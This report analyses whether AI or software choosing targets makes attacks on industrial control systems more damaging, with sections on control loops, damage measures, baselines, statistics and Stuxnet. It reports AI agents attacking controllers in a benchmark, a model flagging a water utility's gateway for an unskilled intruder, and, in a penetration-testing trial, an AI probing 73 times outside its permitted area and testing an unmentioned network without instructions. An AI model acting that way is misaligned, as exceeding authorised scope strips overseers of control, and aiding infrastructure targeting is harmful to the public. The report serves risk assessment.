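# Whether autonomous target selection increases the damage from cyber-physical attacks

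## Industrial control systems and the choice of a target

A cyber-physical attack is a cyberattack that changes what machinery or a physical process does, such as by keeping a pump running when it should stop, opening a breaker, or spinning a centrifuge at the wrong speed. In the best-known cases, people mostly chose which machines to attack and when, often months ahead. In autonomous target selection, software makes these choices during the attack, without a person deciding each case. This report examines the claim that attacks do more damage when software chooses.

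Evidence from 2026 is mixed. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents access to real industrial controllers running simulated processes. The agents caused a sustained physical effect in 75 of 240 runs (31.3%), but the researchers had chosen both the controller and the goal. In October, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported tests by the security company Frenos, which asked ten AI models only to plan attacks on industrial systems. Three models produced complete plans in roughly 90% of attempts, while three that Frenos rated as frontier models did so in between 17.9% and 31.9%. *AI in the Breach*, an account of a real intrusion by the industrial security company Dragos, reported earlier in the year that its investigators had not yet seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. In August, US agencies warned that attackers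 were using AI to write exploitation scripts for Siemens controllers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026). This warning does not contradict Dragos's judgment, because attackers can use AI to write scripts without letting it choose targets.

Nobody in this exchange measured how much the choice of target itself contributes to the damage. An agent may be good at operating a controller and poor at knowing which controller matters, or the reverse.

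### How a control system works

An industrial control system, also called operational technology (OT), is the set of computers, controllers, sensors and actuators that run a physical process. For example, a utility might want to keep the water in a town's tank four metres deep. A sensor measures the depth. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives equipment, compares the reading with the four-metre set point and sends a command to an actuator, in this case the pump that fills the tank. The water rises, the sensor takes another reading, and the cycle repeats. NIST, the US standards institute, gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes for control loops like this one. The loop is called closed because the output feeds back into the input; an open loop would run the pump on fixed settings whatever the depth. Operators follow the process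 on a display, where they can also change the set point.

Processes that can hurt people usually have a second layer, the safety system. It has its own sensors, logic, and valves or switches, and its only job is to bring the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a threshold. A tank of solvent should have one, though a tank of drinking water may not need it. NIST notes that designers traditionally kept safety systems physically and logically separate from the ordinary controls, but that some newer plants let the two communicate or combine them.

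The last protection is mechanical, such as an overflow pipe near the rim of the tank or a relief valve on a pipeline. These devices work by pressure and gravity and have no network connection, so no cyberattack can switch them off, as Cary and Cebul (2020) point out in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*.

Several things can therefore stop an attacker's command from causing damage. The controller may accept a new value that plays no part in the process, as Zhou and colleagues observe. Its own logic may overwrite the value moments later, or the process may drift briefly and recover. If the drift continues, the safety system may trip, and if that fails, the overflow pipe carries the water away. These layers limit how much autonomy can increase the damage by improving the choice of target, since even the best choice of pump cannot raise the water above the overflow pipe.

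### Two stages and a scarce kind of knowledge

Breaking into a plant's network is a separate task from attacking the plant itself. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) set out the standard two-stage model of such attacks. In the first stage, which resembles espionage, the attacker gets into the organisation's network, stays there, collects information about the plant and finds a way through to the control system. In the second, the attacker builds an attack for that particular installation, tests it on similar or identical equipment, and only then uses it. The second stage may begin long after the first. Some attackers skip most of the first stage because some operators connect their controllers directly to the internet.

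Most attackers lack the ability to carry out the second stage. Cary and Cebul, writing for a Georgetown University think tank, say that it requires both a hacker's skill and an industrial engineer's knowledge. The engineer's knowledge, which they call process comprehension and this report calls process knowledge, is a nearly complete understanding of how one plant works. It is scarce partly because what an attacker learns about one plant may not apply to another. Two factories owned by the same company and making the same product by the same process can have very different control systems because of their floor layouts, local regulations and machinery makers. Attackers have stayed inside a target network for as long as seven months before acting. Even looking around a network risks detection. In 2014, spyware called Havex reportedly revealed its presence by triggering an emergency shutdown.

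Green, Krotofil and Abbasi (2017), in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*, start from the remark that attacking industrial systems is "both easy and impossible". The devices have little security built in, and a novice may well get into one, but steering the process to a chosen result while avoiding detection is much harder. Green and colleagues used a testbed to show how much an attacker would have to collect and understand before beginning. They doubt that a hacktivist with public tools could do it.

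In the second quarter of 2026, an intruder destroyed the refrigeration compressors of an Israeli food producer, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, sending the commands was trivial, and the intruder succeeded by understanding refrigeration. Most of the roughly forty incidents that the security company Kaspersky compiled for that quarter were ordinary phishing, backdoors and ransomware. The article probably goes too far in treating knowledge of the machinery as the whole difference between a wrecked plant and a nuisance. Its contrasting case, malware called ZionSiphon, failed partly because of a programming error, which knowledge of chemical engineering would not have fixed.

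Still, if a lack of process knowledge limits these attacks, software that supplies that knowledge could matter a great deal. Supplying it largely means identifying what to attack.

### Which site, which component, which moment

In selecting a target, an attacker chooses a site (such as a particular utility), a component within it (such as a pump, a sensor or one of dozens of breakers) and a moment to attack. Assante and Lee describe targeting as a trade-off between effort, the likelihood of technical success and the risk of detection. In 2015, they acknowledged that a script or tool might identify the victims. They also noted that some attackers spread their tools widely and pick a victim only after they get in, so the order of these choices can vary.

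Choosing a site, a component and a moment requires different information. To choose a site, an attacker needs to know who depends on the plant and how well its owner defends it. Knowledge of the process matters mainly for choosing the component. The best moment depends on the live state of the process, since the same false command to the town's pump has one result when the tank is low and another when it is nearly full. Software might therefore be good at one choice and useless at another. An experiment in which the researchers name the plant and the software decides only when to act is evidence about timing, but not about the other two choices.

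### A scale of autonomy

Software can also take over a choice to different degrees, ranging from no discretion to something like judgment.

At the lowest level of autonomy, people choose the target beforehand and code it into the attack. The standard example is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility. Its makers reportedly tested it on many of the machines involved in enrichment before they used it.

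The next method of target selection is a stored rule, in which the software carries a description of its target and acts only if it finds a match. ZionSiphon was meant to work this way against Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, but an error in its targeting check led it to delete itself. Such software makes a decision only in the sense that it checks whether a system fits the stored description.

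Automated search leaves more of the target selection to the software. Attackers who do not know exactly what equipment is on a network can have the software look for it. Industroyer, the malware behind a short blackout in Kyiv in 2016 (Cary and Cebul call it CRASHOVERRIDE), had modules that identified devices on the utility's network by guesswork. Its operators had still chosen the utility and had to put the modules in the right parts of the network.

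A learned policy changes what it tries based on the result of its last attempt. The examples come from laboratories. Cary and Cebul describe one in which researchers trained a model of a water treatment testbed and let a second algorithm experiment on the model, where it found 27 ways to make a tank overflow. The attacks also worked on the real testbed, which lacked the offline mechanical protection that might have stopped them. The case fits this step a little loosely, since the algorithm learned in simulation, not during an attack.

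At the highest level of autonomy, an AI agent recognises the systems it finds and ranks them as targets. During an intrusion at the water utility of Monterrey, Mexico, Anthropic's model Claude identified an industrial gateway as a valuable target for an intruder who, according to Dragos, had shown no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems. The attempt on the gateway failed, but the episode still counts somewhat against Cary and Cebul's 2020 view that machine learning would help only attackers who were already skilled.

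Damage does not increase with autonomy in these five cases. If anything, it has decreased so far, since Stuxnet, the least autonomous, wrecked centrifuges, while the most autonomous, the Monterrey intrusion, involved a failed password attack. This is weak evidence about the effect of autonomy, because the attackers' resources also differed. Stuxnet's makers had money, time and test equipment, and the Monterrey intruder had a subscription to commercial AI tools. The cases also come from different years, and the AI models of 2026 differ from those of even a year before.

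### What counts as damage

An intruder made a municipal tank overflow in Muleshoe, Texas. Peterson (2026) points out in *Reducing OT Incident Impact Inflation* that the spill amounted to a couple of residential swimming pools. It still led to a congressional hearing, so the attention an attack gets is a poor measure of its damage. There are several better measures, but they give conflicting results.

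The most direct measure of damage is equipment destroyed, counted in machines or in the time and money it takes to replace them. Interrupted services are usually measured in customers multiplied by hours. Peterson, who writes on industrial security, proposes a similar measure, Impacted People Days. The Muleshoe attack scores zero because drinking water never stopped. An attack that left 160 households around Erris, in Ireland, without water for two days scores 960, assuming three people to a household. The ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel supplier to the eastern United States, scores at least in the tens of millions. The Colonial score shows the weakness of the measure, which counts a driver stuck in a petrol queue the same as a person without running water.

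Power companies can also count energy not delivered, which is the lost power multiplied by the time, so losing 100 megawatts for three hours is 300 megawatt-hours. A blackout on an industrial estate cuts off few customers but a lot of energy, and a suburban blackout does the reverse, so a method of selecting targets could look effective by one measure and ineffective by the other. Cost expresses all the damage in money, but published totals tend to combine repairs, lost sales and investigation costs. Injuries should be counted separately. They are rare, but MITRE's *Damage to Property* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes a Polish student who interfered with the trams of Łódź by remote control, reportedly derailing four and injuring people on board.

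Peterson also proposes a single score for the public, modeled on the Richter scale. Scorers rate an incident from 1 to 10 for severity, reach and duration, then multiply the ratings and divide by 100. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid scores 2.9, Colonial Pipeline 3.9 and Muleshoe 0.0. Because the ratings are multiplied, a disaster at one site scores low. A factory incident rated 10 for severity, 10 for duration and the minimum of 1 for reach scores 1.0, about a third of the score for the Ukrainian attack. Peterson intends the score for journalists and officials and says that plant owners need a finer measure. A finer measure is also needed to judge whether software chose the right valve.

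All these units must account for the difference between disruption and destruction. Disruption ends when the operators regain control, while destruction lasts until somebody repairs or replaces the equipment. The 2016 Kyiv blackout was short and left no lasting damage, but the food plant needed new compressors. Assante and Lee argue that disruption is much easier to cause, because stopping a control system takes far less understanding than driving it to a planned result. MITRE's catalogue adds an awkward intermediate category, loss of protection, in which the attacker has disabled the equipment that would have limited a fault but nothing has broken yet, and perhaps nothing will.

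Disruption also accounts for most of the recorded cases. Peterson cites a count of 76 cyberattacks with physical consequences in 2024, and 66 of them came from ransomware or a similar incident in the victim's office systems. As far as the count shows, nobody needed to choose a valve or a breaker in those 66, so an analyst who uses all 76 will mostly be studying cases in which component selection played no part.

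"More damage" can then mean higher conversion, the share of intrusions with control access that produce a lasting physical effect, or higher severity, the size of the harm once such an effect occurs. Software that chose targets well might raise either without changing the other. It might help more intruders break a pump without increasing the harm from each broken pump, or it might make the worst attacks more harmful without changing how many succeed.

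## Choosing what to compare an attack with

"More damage", whether through higher conversion or higher severity, means more than another attack would have done, and that other attack is the baseline. People who quote results about AI often leave out the baseline. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run human uplift studies, which are experiments on how much access to AI changes what people can do. One interviewee gave the example of Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. Programmers already had autocomplete, so a study of Copilot measures what it adds to autocomplete.

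An analyst can compare an attack that selects its targets autonomously with four main alternatives: an attack with no target selection, an attack on a random target, a fixed script written with inside knowledge, and an attack directed by a human expert.

### What each baseline can show

An attacker who selects targets can be compared with one who acts on whatever equipment they reach, as soon as they reach it. Much ordinary cybercrime works roughly this way, so the comparison shows how an attacker who selects differs from the usual one. It is a poor test of selection itself, because attackers who don't select reach the equipment that owners left exposed, and plants with exposed equipment may be small or badly run. Hitting everything can also do more harm than choosing well. Selection matters most when the attacker can reach only part of a plant or has only one chance.

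Random selection means drawing the site, component or moment of an attack by lot. Hardly any real attacker would do this, but researchers can repeat it thousands of times in a simulation to see how much the choice matters. If an attack at a random moment does nearly as much harm as one at the best moment, neither software nor a person can gain much by choosing when to attack. Doing more damage than random selection does not show that an attack needed sophisticated software, since a one-line rule might have done just as well.

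Comparing autonomous target selection with a fixed script, in which someone who knows the plant chooses the target beforehand, shows what deciding during the attack adds to deciding in advance. Cary and Cebul call full knowledge of the plant, with every step programmed, the most demanding way to prepare and also the most reliable, so the script is a strong baseline. However, the plant may have changed since the script's author last saw it. The comparison is fair only if both sides have the same information. If the script's author had the plant's drawings and the software did not, more damage from the script would mainly show the value of the drawings. A test that measures only harm also ignores the months of work that went into the script.

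A human expert is the best baseline for judging whether software does more damage than a person would. It is also the hardest to set up, because researchers have to decide which expert to use, what tools to provide and how much time to allow. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites reviews that found human baselines with small or convenience samples, different test questions for people and machines, and averages with no margin of error.

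A trial of hacking skill shows how much the result depends on which person the AI is compared with. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, gave 40 penetration testers, people who break into networks with permission to find weaknesses, eight hours each on identical copies of a network. Half of them could use an AI agent. The same AI also worked alone, once, and every attempt earned points for each weakness found. The AI alone scored 76, which was nearly three times the average of the testers without AI (26.75) and almost six times their median (13), but less than half their best score (158). Testers with AI averaged 65.95, slightly less than the AI alone. However, the AI alone never got from the outer network to an internal machine, while 13 of the 20 testers with AI and three of the 20 without did. The trial tested intrusion, not sabotage, and the AI's single run may have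 been lucky or unlucky. Still, the strongest comparison for autonomous software may now be a person with AI, which none of the four baselines quite covers.

Baselines also change over time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI tests in chemistry and biology, warns that search engines now have AI built in, so people in a group meant to work without AI may use it anyway. An expert in 2026 also has better everyday tools than an expert in 2023. The measured gain from a piece of software can therefore shrink even when the software is as good as before. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem, in which small shifts in the baseline hide a large rise in what people and machines can do.

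### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Researchers simulate an attack on a plant 100 times for each way of choosing when to attack, and count the trials that end in harm.

| Who or what chooses the moment | Harmful trials out of 100 | Software's result divided by this one | Extra harmful trials with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 2 | 22 | 42 |
| A human expert | 40 | 1.1 | 4 |
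| Software | 44 | | |

An attack timed by software is 22 times as harmful as one timed at random and 1.1 times as harmful as one timed by an expert. The expert's attack is already 20 times as harmful as the random one, so nearly all of the software's advantage over chance comes from good timing that an expert could also achieve. The right comparison depends on the attacker. For a group with no engineer, the software replaces guesswork, so the factor of 22 is relevant. For an intelligence service with engineers on its staff, the software replaces their work and adds at most 10% to the harm.

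Even the 10% is doubtful, because with 100 trials on each side, chance could easily produce a gap of four. The 95% interval runs from about 10 fewer harmful trials to about 18 more. Researchers would need about 2,400 trials of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 40% and 44% at the usual 5% threshold for a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the number to about 4,000.

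The comparison with chance has the opposite weakness. Software clearly beats chance, but the size of the ratio depends on only two harmful trials. If chance had produced one, the ratio would be 44, with four it would be 11, and with none it would be undefined. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty with attacks that nobody has yet made, such as an attack by novices on the controls of a uranium-processing plant. When the baseline is zero, an analyst has to estimate the number of attacks directly, because any multiple of zero is still zero.

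An analyst should ask for the absolute difference as well as the ratio. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology questions as novices without it. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a gain of 12 percentage points, so novices with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong. The ratio of those two percentages is about 3.4, and the reported 4.16 appears to be a ratio of odds.

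The word "uplift" also adds a small bias. According to the guidelines for trials, it presumes improvement, while a treatment effect can be positive, zero or negative. In the example, the software might have caused harm in 30 trials and the expert in 40, so a researcher looking for uplift should be ready to report a negative effect.

### Four factors

The example concerns a single factor, the chance that an attacker who already has control does harm. To get from there to damage in the world, an analyst needs three more:

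expected damage = attempts × chance of control access × conversion × severity

Attempts are the attacks launched in a given period, usually a year. The chance of control access is the share of attempts in which the attacker gains control of industrial equipment. Conversion and severity keep their earlier meanings, with severity taken as an average. Murray and colleagues similarly multiply the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per success. Splitting success into access and conversion is useful for industrial attacks because software may be good at one and poor at the other.

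Autonomy could raise the number of attempts, since software can work on many sites at once and may encourage attackers who would otherwise not try. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, including sabotage at a small and at a large infrastructure facility, and the number of attempts per attacker was not the main reason for higher risk in any of them. They attributed this to the danger of attracting the police and a shortage of infrastructure. This evidence is weak because human experts estimated the effect of AI only for the ransomware model, and a language model simulated experts for the other eight. For ransomware, the human experts' estimates of the increase were much larger than the language model's, in places more than ten times larger. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

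Software that chooses sites could also raise the chance of access by looking for weakly defended ones, but it may also waste effort. In the trial of penetration testers, the AI working alone made 73 attempts on machines outside the permitted area and still reached no internal machine. Of the 20 human testers with AI, 15 went outside the permitted area, compared with two of the 20 without it. In one session, the AI found a part of the network that nobody had mentioned and began testing it without instructions, which is a crude form of autonomous target selection. In a real attack, every extra probe gives the defenders another chance to notice the attacker.

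Choosing which component to attack and when mainly affects conversion. Zhou and colleagues varied how much of the simulated process their AI agents could observe. Among runs in which an agent had already changed a value that affected the process, success rose from 44.2% with a narrow view to 64.0% with a fuller one. Good information about the plant's state seems to help software as it would help an engineer.

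The severity of an attack depends most on the site. Murray and colleagues call the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims "target uplift", and have no simple equation for it. In their two infrastructure models, AI drew more attackers towards large facilities than towards small ones, but successful attacks increased less at large facilities than at small ones.

### Why the factors do not stay separate

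The formula is convenient because an analyst can estimate each factor separately. The US government used a similar formula to set priorities for protecting infrastructure. Cox (2008) criticised that formula in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, partly because it ignores correlations among its terms.

Multiplying the average chance of access by the average harm can give the wrong expected harm when the sites that are easiest to get into are also the ones where an attack does the least harm. In a hypothetical country, half of the water utilities are small and half are large. Attackers get into 20% of the small ones they try, and a successful attack does one unit of harm. They get into 2% of the large ones, where a successful attack does ten units. An analyst who multiplies the averages, 11% and 5.5 units, expects about 0.6 units of harm per attempt. The correct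 figure is 0.2, because each kind of utility yields 0.2 per attempt. Software that learned to prefer the small utilities would raise the chance of access and lower the severity, but leave the expected harm per attempt unchanged. Analysts can avoid the error by multiplying access by harm separately for each kind of site, then averaging the results according to each kind's share of attempts.

Waiting also links the number of attempts to the chance that each one succeeds. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine an attacker who acts only on days when the chance of success is above some level. A more patient attacker sets a higher level, so they make fewer attempts and succeed in a larger share of them. A measured success rate therefore reflects patience as well as skill, and an experiment that lets software wait for a good moment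 also has to count the attacks it never made.

In another example from Brown and Cox, an attacker can carry out only one of two plans, A with a 30% chance of working and B with a 60% chance. Without further information, the attacker always picks B and succeeds 60 times in 100. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether each plan would work, at least one would in 72 cases out of 100, and the attacker does not attack in the other 28. The success rate per attempt rises from 60% to 100%, but the number of successes rises only from 60 to 72. Attacks also become rarer, which Brown and Cox count as a reduction in the threat, but for a defender who cares about damage, the number that matters is the 72 successes.

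### Worse disasters and more ordinary damage

Expected damage is an average, so autonomy can raise it either by making minor incidents more common or by adding a small chance of a disaster. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one kind of software doubles a country's minor incidents from 50 to 100 a year, at $1 million each. Another kind leaves minor incidents unchanged but creates a 5% chance each year of a $1 billion disaster. Either adds $50 million a year to expected damage. An analyst would probably notice the extra minor incidents within a year, but there is a 77% chance that the second kind of software would cause no disaster in its first five years and would look harmless throughout.

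A tool can make ordinary outcomes more frequent without making the worst outcome worse. In the trial of penetration testers, AI more than doubled the average score, but the top score was 135 with AI and 158 without it. Each group had 20 people, so the top score depends heavily on who took part, and the result is only suggestive. Still, it is roughly the opposite of Cary and Cebul's expectation that only skilled attackers would gain.

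An expert attacking a single plant may already come close to the worst outcome that the mechanical protection and the size of the equipment allow. If so, software could add little to the worst case there, however well it chose its targets. It is more likely to cause a larger disaster by attacking many plants at once, which few teams of experts have the staff to do.

Analysts sometimes give rare catastrophes too little weight and sometimes too much. Murray and colleagues warn that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, meaning that rare catastrophes make up much of the total, and that experts find it hard to allow for such events when estimating averages. They suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* argues that in the decade after the attacks of September 2001, US officials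 fixated on worst cases, neglected how unlikely they were, and judged risks in relative terms when they should have used absolute ones. An estimate that gives both the expected damage and the probability that damage exceeds some large sum avoids most of these mistakes.

### How the judgment goes wrong

The most common error is to read a conditional result as an unconditional one. Zhou and colleagues reported that agents succeeded in 31.3% of 240 runs, but the agents started with a connection to the controller and a description of the process, so the figure excludes the work of getting in. Among the 137 runs in which the agent changed a value that affected the process, 75, or 55%, succeeded. If only 2% of attempts on real plants gained control access, a figure invented for illustration, the overall success rate would be about 0.6%. A percentage given without saying what the attacker had at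 the start is a sign of this error.

Simulations often leave out the equipment that protects real plants, so an analyst can check whether the model includes a safety system, mechanical protection and operators who might notice something odd. Leaving these out does not always invalidate a comparison. If protection stopped nine in ten harmful trials in the worked example, however the moment was chosen, the results would be 0.2, 4 and 4.4 in 100. The ratios would stay the same, but the extra harm from software over chance would fall from 42 trials in 100 to about four. Protection that responds to extreme conditions would change the comparison more, because it would stop the most damaging choices first and narrow the gap between a good selector and a mediocre one.

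Biology offers a rough parallel to the move from simulation to real equipment. In an eight-week trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five practical tasks, some using AI and others only the internet. AI had produced a large gain on computer-based tasks. In the laboratory, it produced no significant gain on the main outcome and a modest benefit at intermediate steps, according to the comparison of studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). The tasks and AI models differed between the studies, so the physical setting may not explain all of the gap.

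A baseline can also leave no room for improvement. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes volunteers who mostly completed the procedure without any AI, so a comparison could hardly have shown a gain. In an attack simulation, a high rate of harm from randomly chosen targets is a sign of the same problem.

Unreported failures distort both the incident record and the laboratory evidence. Murray and colleagues note that attackers publish little, and that what they reveal is mostly about attacks that worked. Victims may stay silent to protect their reputations. Researchers also withhold results, and three of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees were unlikely ever to be published, for commercial or security reasons. *Selection Bias in Comparative Politics* describes how people who study only cases with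 a certain outcome mistake any feature those cases share for the cause. Even if every attack that wrecked a machine involved careful targeting, careful targeting may have been just as common among the attacks that failed, so a list of successes with no count of attempts is suspect.

Even a complete record of damaging attacks would be short. King and Zeng (2001) address a similar problem with wars, which are vastly outnumbered by the cases in which no war broke out. In *Explaining Rare Events in International Relations*, they recommend collecting all the events and only a small sample of the non-events, and spending the effort saved on measuring each case well. For industrial attacks, this would mean studying every intrusion that damaged equipment alongside a sample of intrusions that reached the controls and damaged nothing, and recording who or what chose the target in each. Such data can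 show whether autonomous selection is more common among the damaging cases, but estimating how often intrusions cause damage also requires knowing what fraction of the harmless ones the sample contains. In a companion article, *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, King and Zeng show that the usual statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes tends to underestimate the probability of rare events, and offer corrections.

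No correction helps much when there are only a handful of cases. Even if 20 known intrusions with autonomous target selection had all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) admit in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that there is too little data on actual harm from AI to test their risk models properly. An analyst can check how much a conclusion depends on any single incident by removing them one at a time. For instance, the impression that the least autonomous attacks have done the most damage depends heavily on Stuxnet.

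Finally, many attackers did not want to do as much damage as possible. A ransomware gang wants the victim to recover once it has paid, and a government may want to send a warning without starting a war. The harm they caused is a poor guide to what a person could have done with the same access. Researchers usually tell their software to cause a particular harm, so comparing its results with past incidents will overstate its advantage over human attackers. A ransom demand is a sign that an attacker held back, and so is access to equipment that the attacker never touched.

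## Stuxnet and other malware built for one target

The makers of Stuxnet deliberately limited the damage it did, partly through how they selected the target. People chose the plant and the machines years before the malware arrived, so the software only had to check whether it had reached them. The case is good evidence about target selection, though mostly about the harm it can prevent.

### The aim and the preparation

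Natanz is Iran's main plant for enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that reactors and bombs need. It uses centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed. Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, recounts how the United States came to attack the plant. Israel was pressing for a military strike, the Bush administration thought another war politically untenable, and diplomacy might not have reassured Israel. President Bush reportedly asked for a third option, which led to Olympic Games, a covert operation that the United States and Israel developed together.

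According to the journalist Kim Zetter, in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, Stuxnet's makers wanted to do a little damage at a time, so that engineers could not find the cause, and to slow enrichment until Iran returned to negotiations. Her chronology shows how early they chose the target. In November 2005, someone registered internet domains for controlling Stuxnet. Early in 2006, the developers tested the sabotage in the United States and presented the results to Bush, who approved the operation. A Dutch mole installed the malware in Iran in the autumn of 2007. The breakages that most analysts link to Stuxnet came in late 2009 or early 2010, about four years after the domains were registered.

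### A check that kept it inactive

Stuxnet spread far beyond Natanz but sabotaged nothing on nearly all the machines it infected. Its later versions reached more than 100,000 machines in and outside Iran, according to an article by Zetter reposted on the blog El Derecho del Ciberespacio (2013). *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) describes how it looked for a particular combination of industrial equipment before acting and stayed inactive if it didn't find it. As late as 2014, the political scientist Jon Lindsay knew of no other cyberattack that had damaged physical infrastructure, so if Stuxnet broke machinery elsewhere, the damage was not in the public record.

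Many other plants used the Siemens controller that Stuxnet looked for, so without the rest of the check, the malware might have sent commands meant for centrifuges to other kinds of machinery. Nobody knows how much harm that would have done. The commands would probably have had no effect in most plants, but in a few they might have stopped a process or broken something. The check prevented whatever harm there would have been, but it added almost nothing to the damage at Natanz, where the same malware without a check would have attacked the same centrifuges.

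The check may have indirectly helped the attack on Natanz, because wrecked machinery in another country would have exposed the operation sooner. Stuxnet went undetected for three years, but the check did not prevent every side effect. Zetter reports that Stuxnet was discovered after it had spread to machines outside Natanz and made them crash.

Stuxnet's wide spread also makes its success rate easy to get wrong. The rate should be calculated from the number of matching controllers that Stuxnet reached, which is unknown, according to the control-system security consultant Ralph Langner (2013) in *Stuxnet's Secret Twin*. Counting every infected machine as an attempt would give one success in more than 100,000 and make Stuxnet look ineffective. But most of those machines presumably controlled no machinery, and Stuxnet was supposed to do nothing on the others. How far malware spreads and what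 it attacks are separate design choices, a distinction reflected in Singer's description of an attack with global reach and a very specific target in *Stuxnet And Its Hidden Lessons On the Ethics Of Cyberweapons* (2015).

If an AI agent replaced Stuxnet's stored check, the effect on harm would depend on how broadly the agent's makers defined the target. An agent told to sabotage any plant in a country could do more total damage than Stuxnet did, but the increase would come from the broader target definition. To learn whether the agent chose targets better, an analyst would have to compare it with a stored check that used an equally broad definition.

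### About 1,000 centrifuges

Albright, a physicist who runs a think tank on nuclear proliferation, and his colleagues worked from the quarterly reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The number of centrifuges installed at Natanz peaked at 8,692 in November 2009. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 of them, or 11.5%. The worst trouble was in module A26, a section of the plant with 18 groups of 164 centrifuges each. In June 2009, 12 of the groups were enriching uranium. By November only six were, and by February 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18. *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (Warrick, 2011) reports that UN officials followed the removals through surveillance cameras and that hundreds of new machines soon replaced the lost ones.

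The link between these losses and Stuxnet is an inference, though a fairly good one. Details in the code fit the type of centrifuge Iran used, and the dates fit an Iranian official's statement about when a virus reached the country's nuclear sites. But Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz had the kinds of equipment Stuxnet looked for, and the IAEA did not know either. A batch of badly made parts might also have caused the losses, although this would not explain why the machines in A26 took so long to break. Iran's president admitted that malware had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges", while the head of its atomic energy organisation said staff had caught the virus before it did any harm.

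Iran's centrifuges also broke often without Stuxnet. Albright and colleagues cite officials close to the IAEA for a normal failure rate of up to 10% a year. At 10%, about 430 of the 8,692 machines would fail in six months. If Iran replaced the 1,000 over six months and that total included ordinary failures, Stuxnet would have broken about 570. The number could be somewhat higher, since many of the installed machines were not running and there would have been fewer ordinary failures. USIP's *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks* gives an estimate of about 2,000 breakages in the plant from its start in 2007, so the winter of 2009–10 accounted for roughly half of them.

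Analysts who accept the figure of 1,000 still disagree about whether the loss mattered. Langner, quoted in Help Net Security's *Researcher offers new perspective on Stuxnet-wielding sabotage program*, estimates that Stuxnet set the Iranian programme back by more than two years. Lindsay thinks it produced at best "only a temporary slow-down" in the enrichment rate, according to Cato Institute's *Cyberwar Iran Won't Work. Here's Why*. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) calls the evidence of any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive", judges the 2009 version neither very effective nor well timed, and suggests that it may even have benefited Tehran on balance.

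The production figures support the sceptics. Output of low-enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, while the centrifuges were breaking. The Cato Institute notes that Iran's stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Albright and colleagues concluded in a 2011 update, quoted in the Iran Times, that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion without delaying the build-up of enriched uranium.

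But a growing stockpile does not rule out a delay, because it might have grown faster without Stuxnet. Measuring the delay requires an estimate of what Iran would have produced otherwise, which is difficult because the plant was already running well below its design output for other reasons. Langner's figure of two years depends on such an estimate, and he concedes in his article that the actual impact is unclear. For a forecast, the defensible estimate of Stuxnet's damage is several hundred to 1,000 broken machines and a delay of zero to about two years.

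### Could better selection have done more?

Better software could hardly have chosen a better site. The attackers wanted to slow enrichment, and Natanz was where Iran did most of it.

More flexible target selection might have found more machines inside the plant. Module A24, which was about the same size as A26, showed no widespread damage. Albright and colleagues suggest that Iran may have replaced broken machines there quickly, that the malware may never have reached the module, or that the module's equipment may not have matched what the malware checked for. The check would have limited the damage only in the last case. If more flexible selection had then destroyed another 1,000 machines in A24, the total would have been about 2,000, or 23% of the plant. An extra 1,000 is a generous estimate, since the attackers would also have needed sabotage that worked on the unfamiliar equipment. It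 is also unclear whether safety systems outside the infected controls saved some centrifuges.

Langner thinks the attackers could also have broken far more machines at once but chose not to. He calls Stuxnet a "low-yield weapon" that shortened the life of the centrifuges. In his view, destroying every running centrifuge at once would have delayed Iran less, because Iran could make them on an industrial scale and had many in stock.

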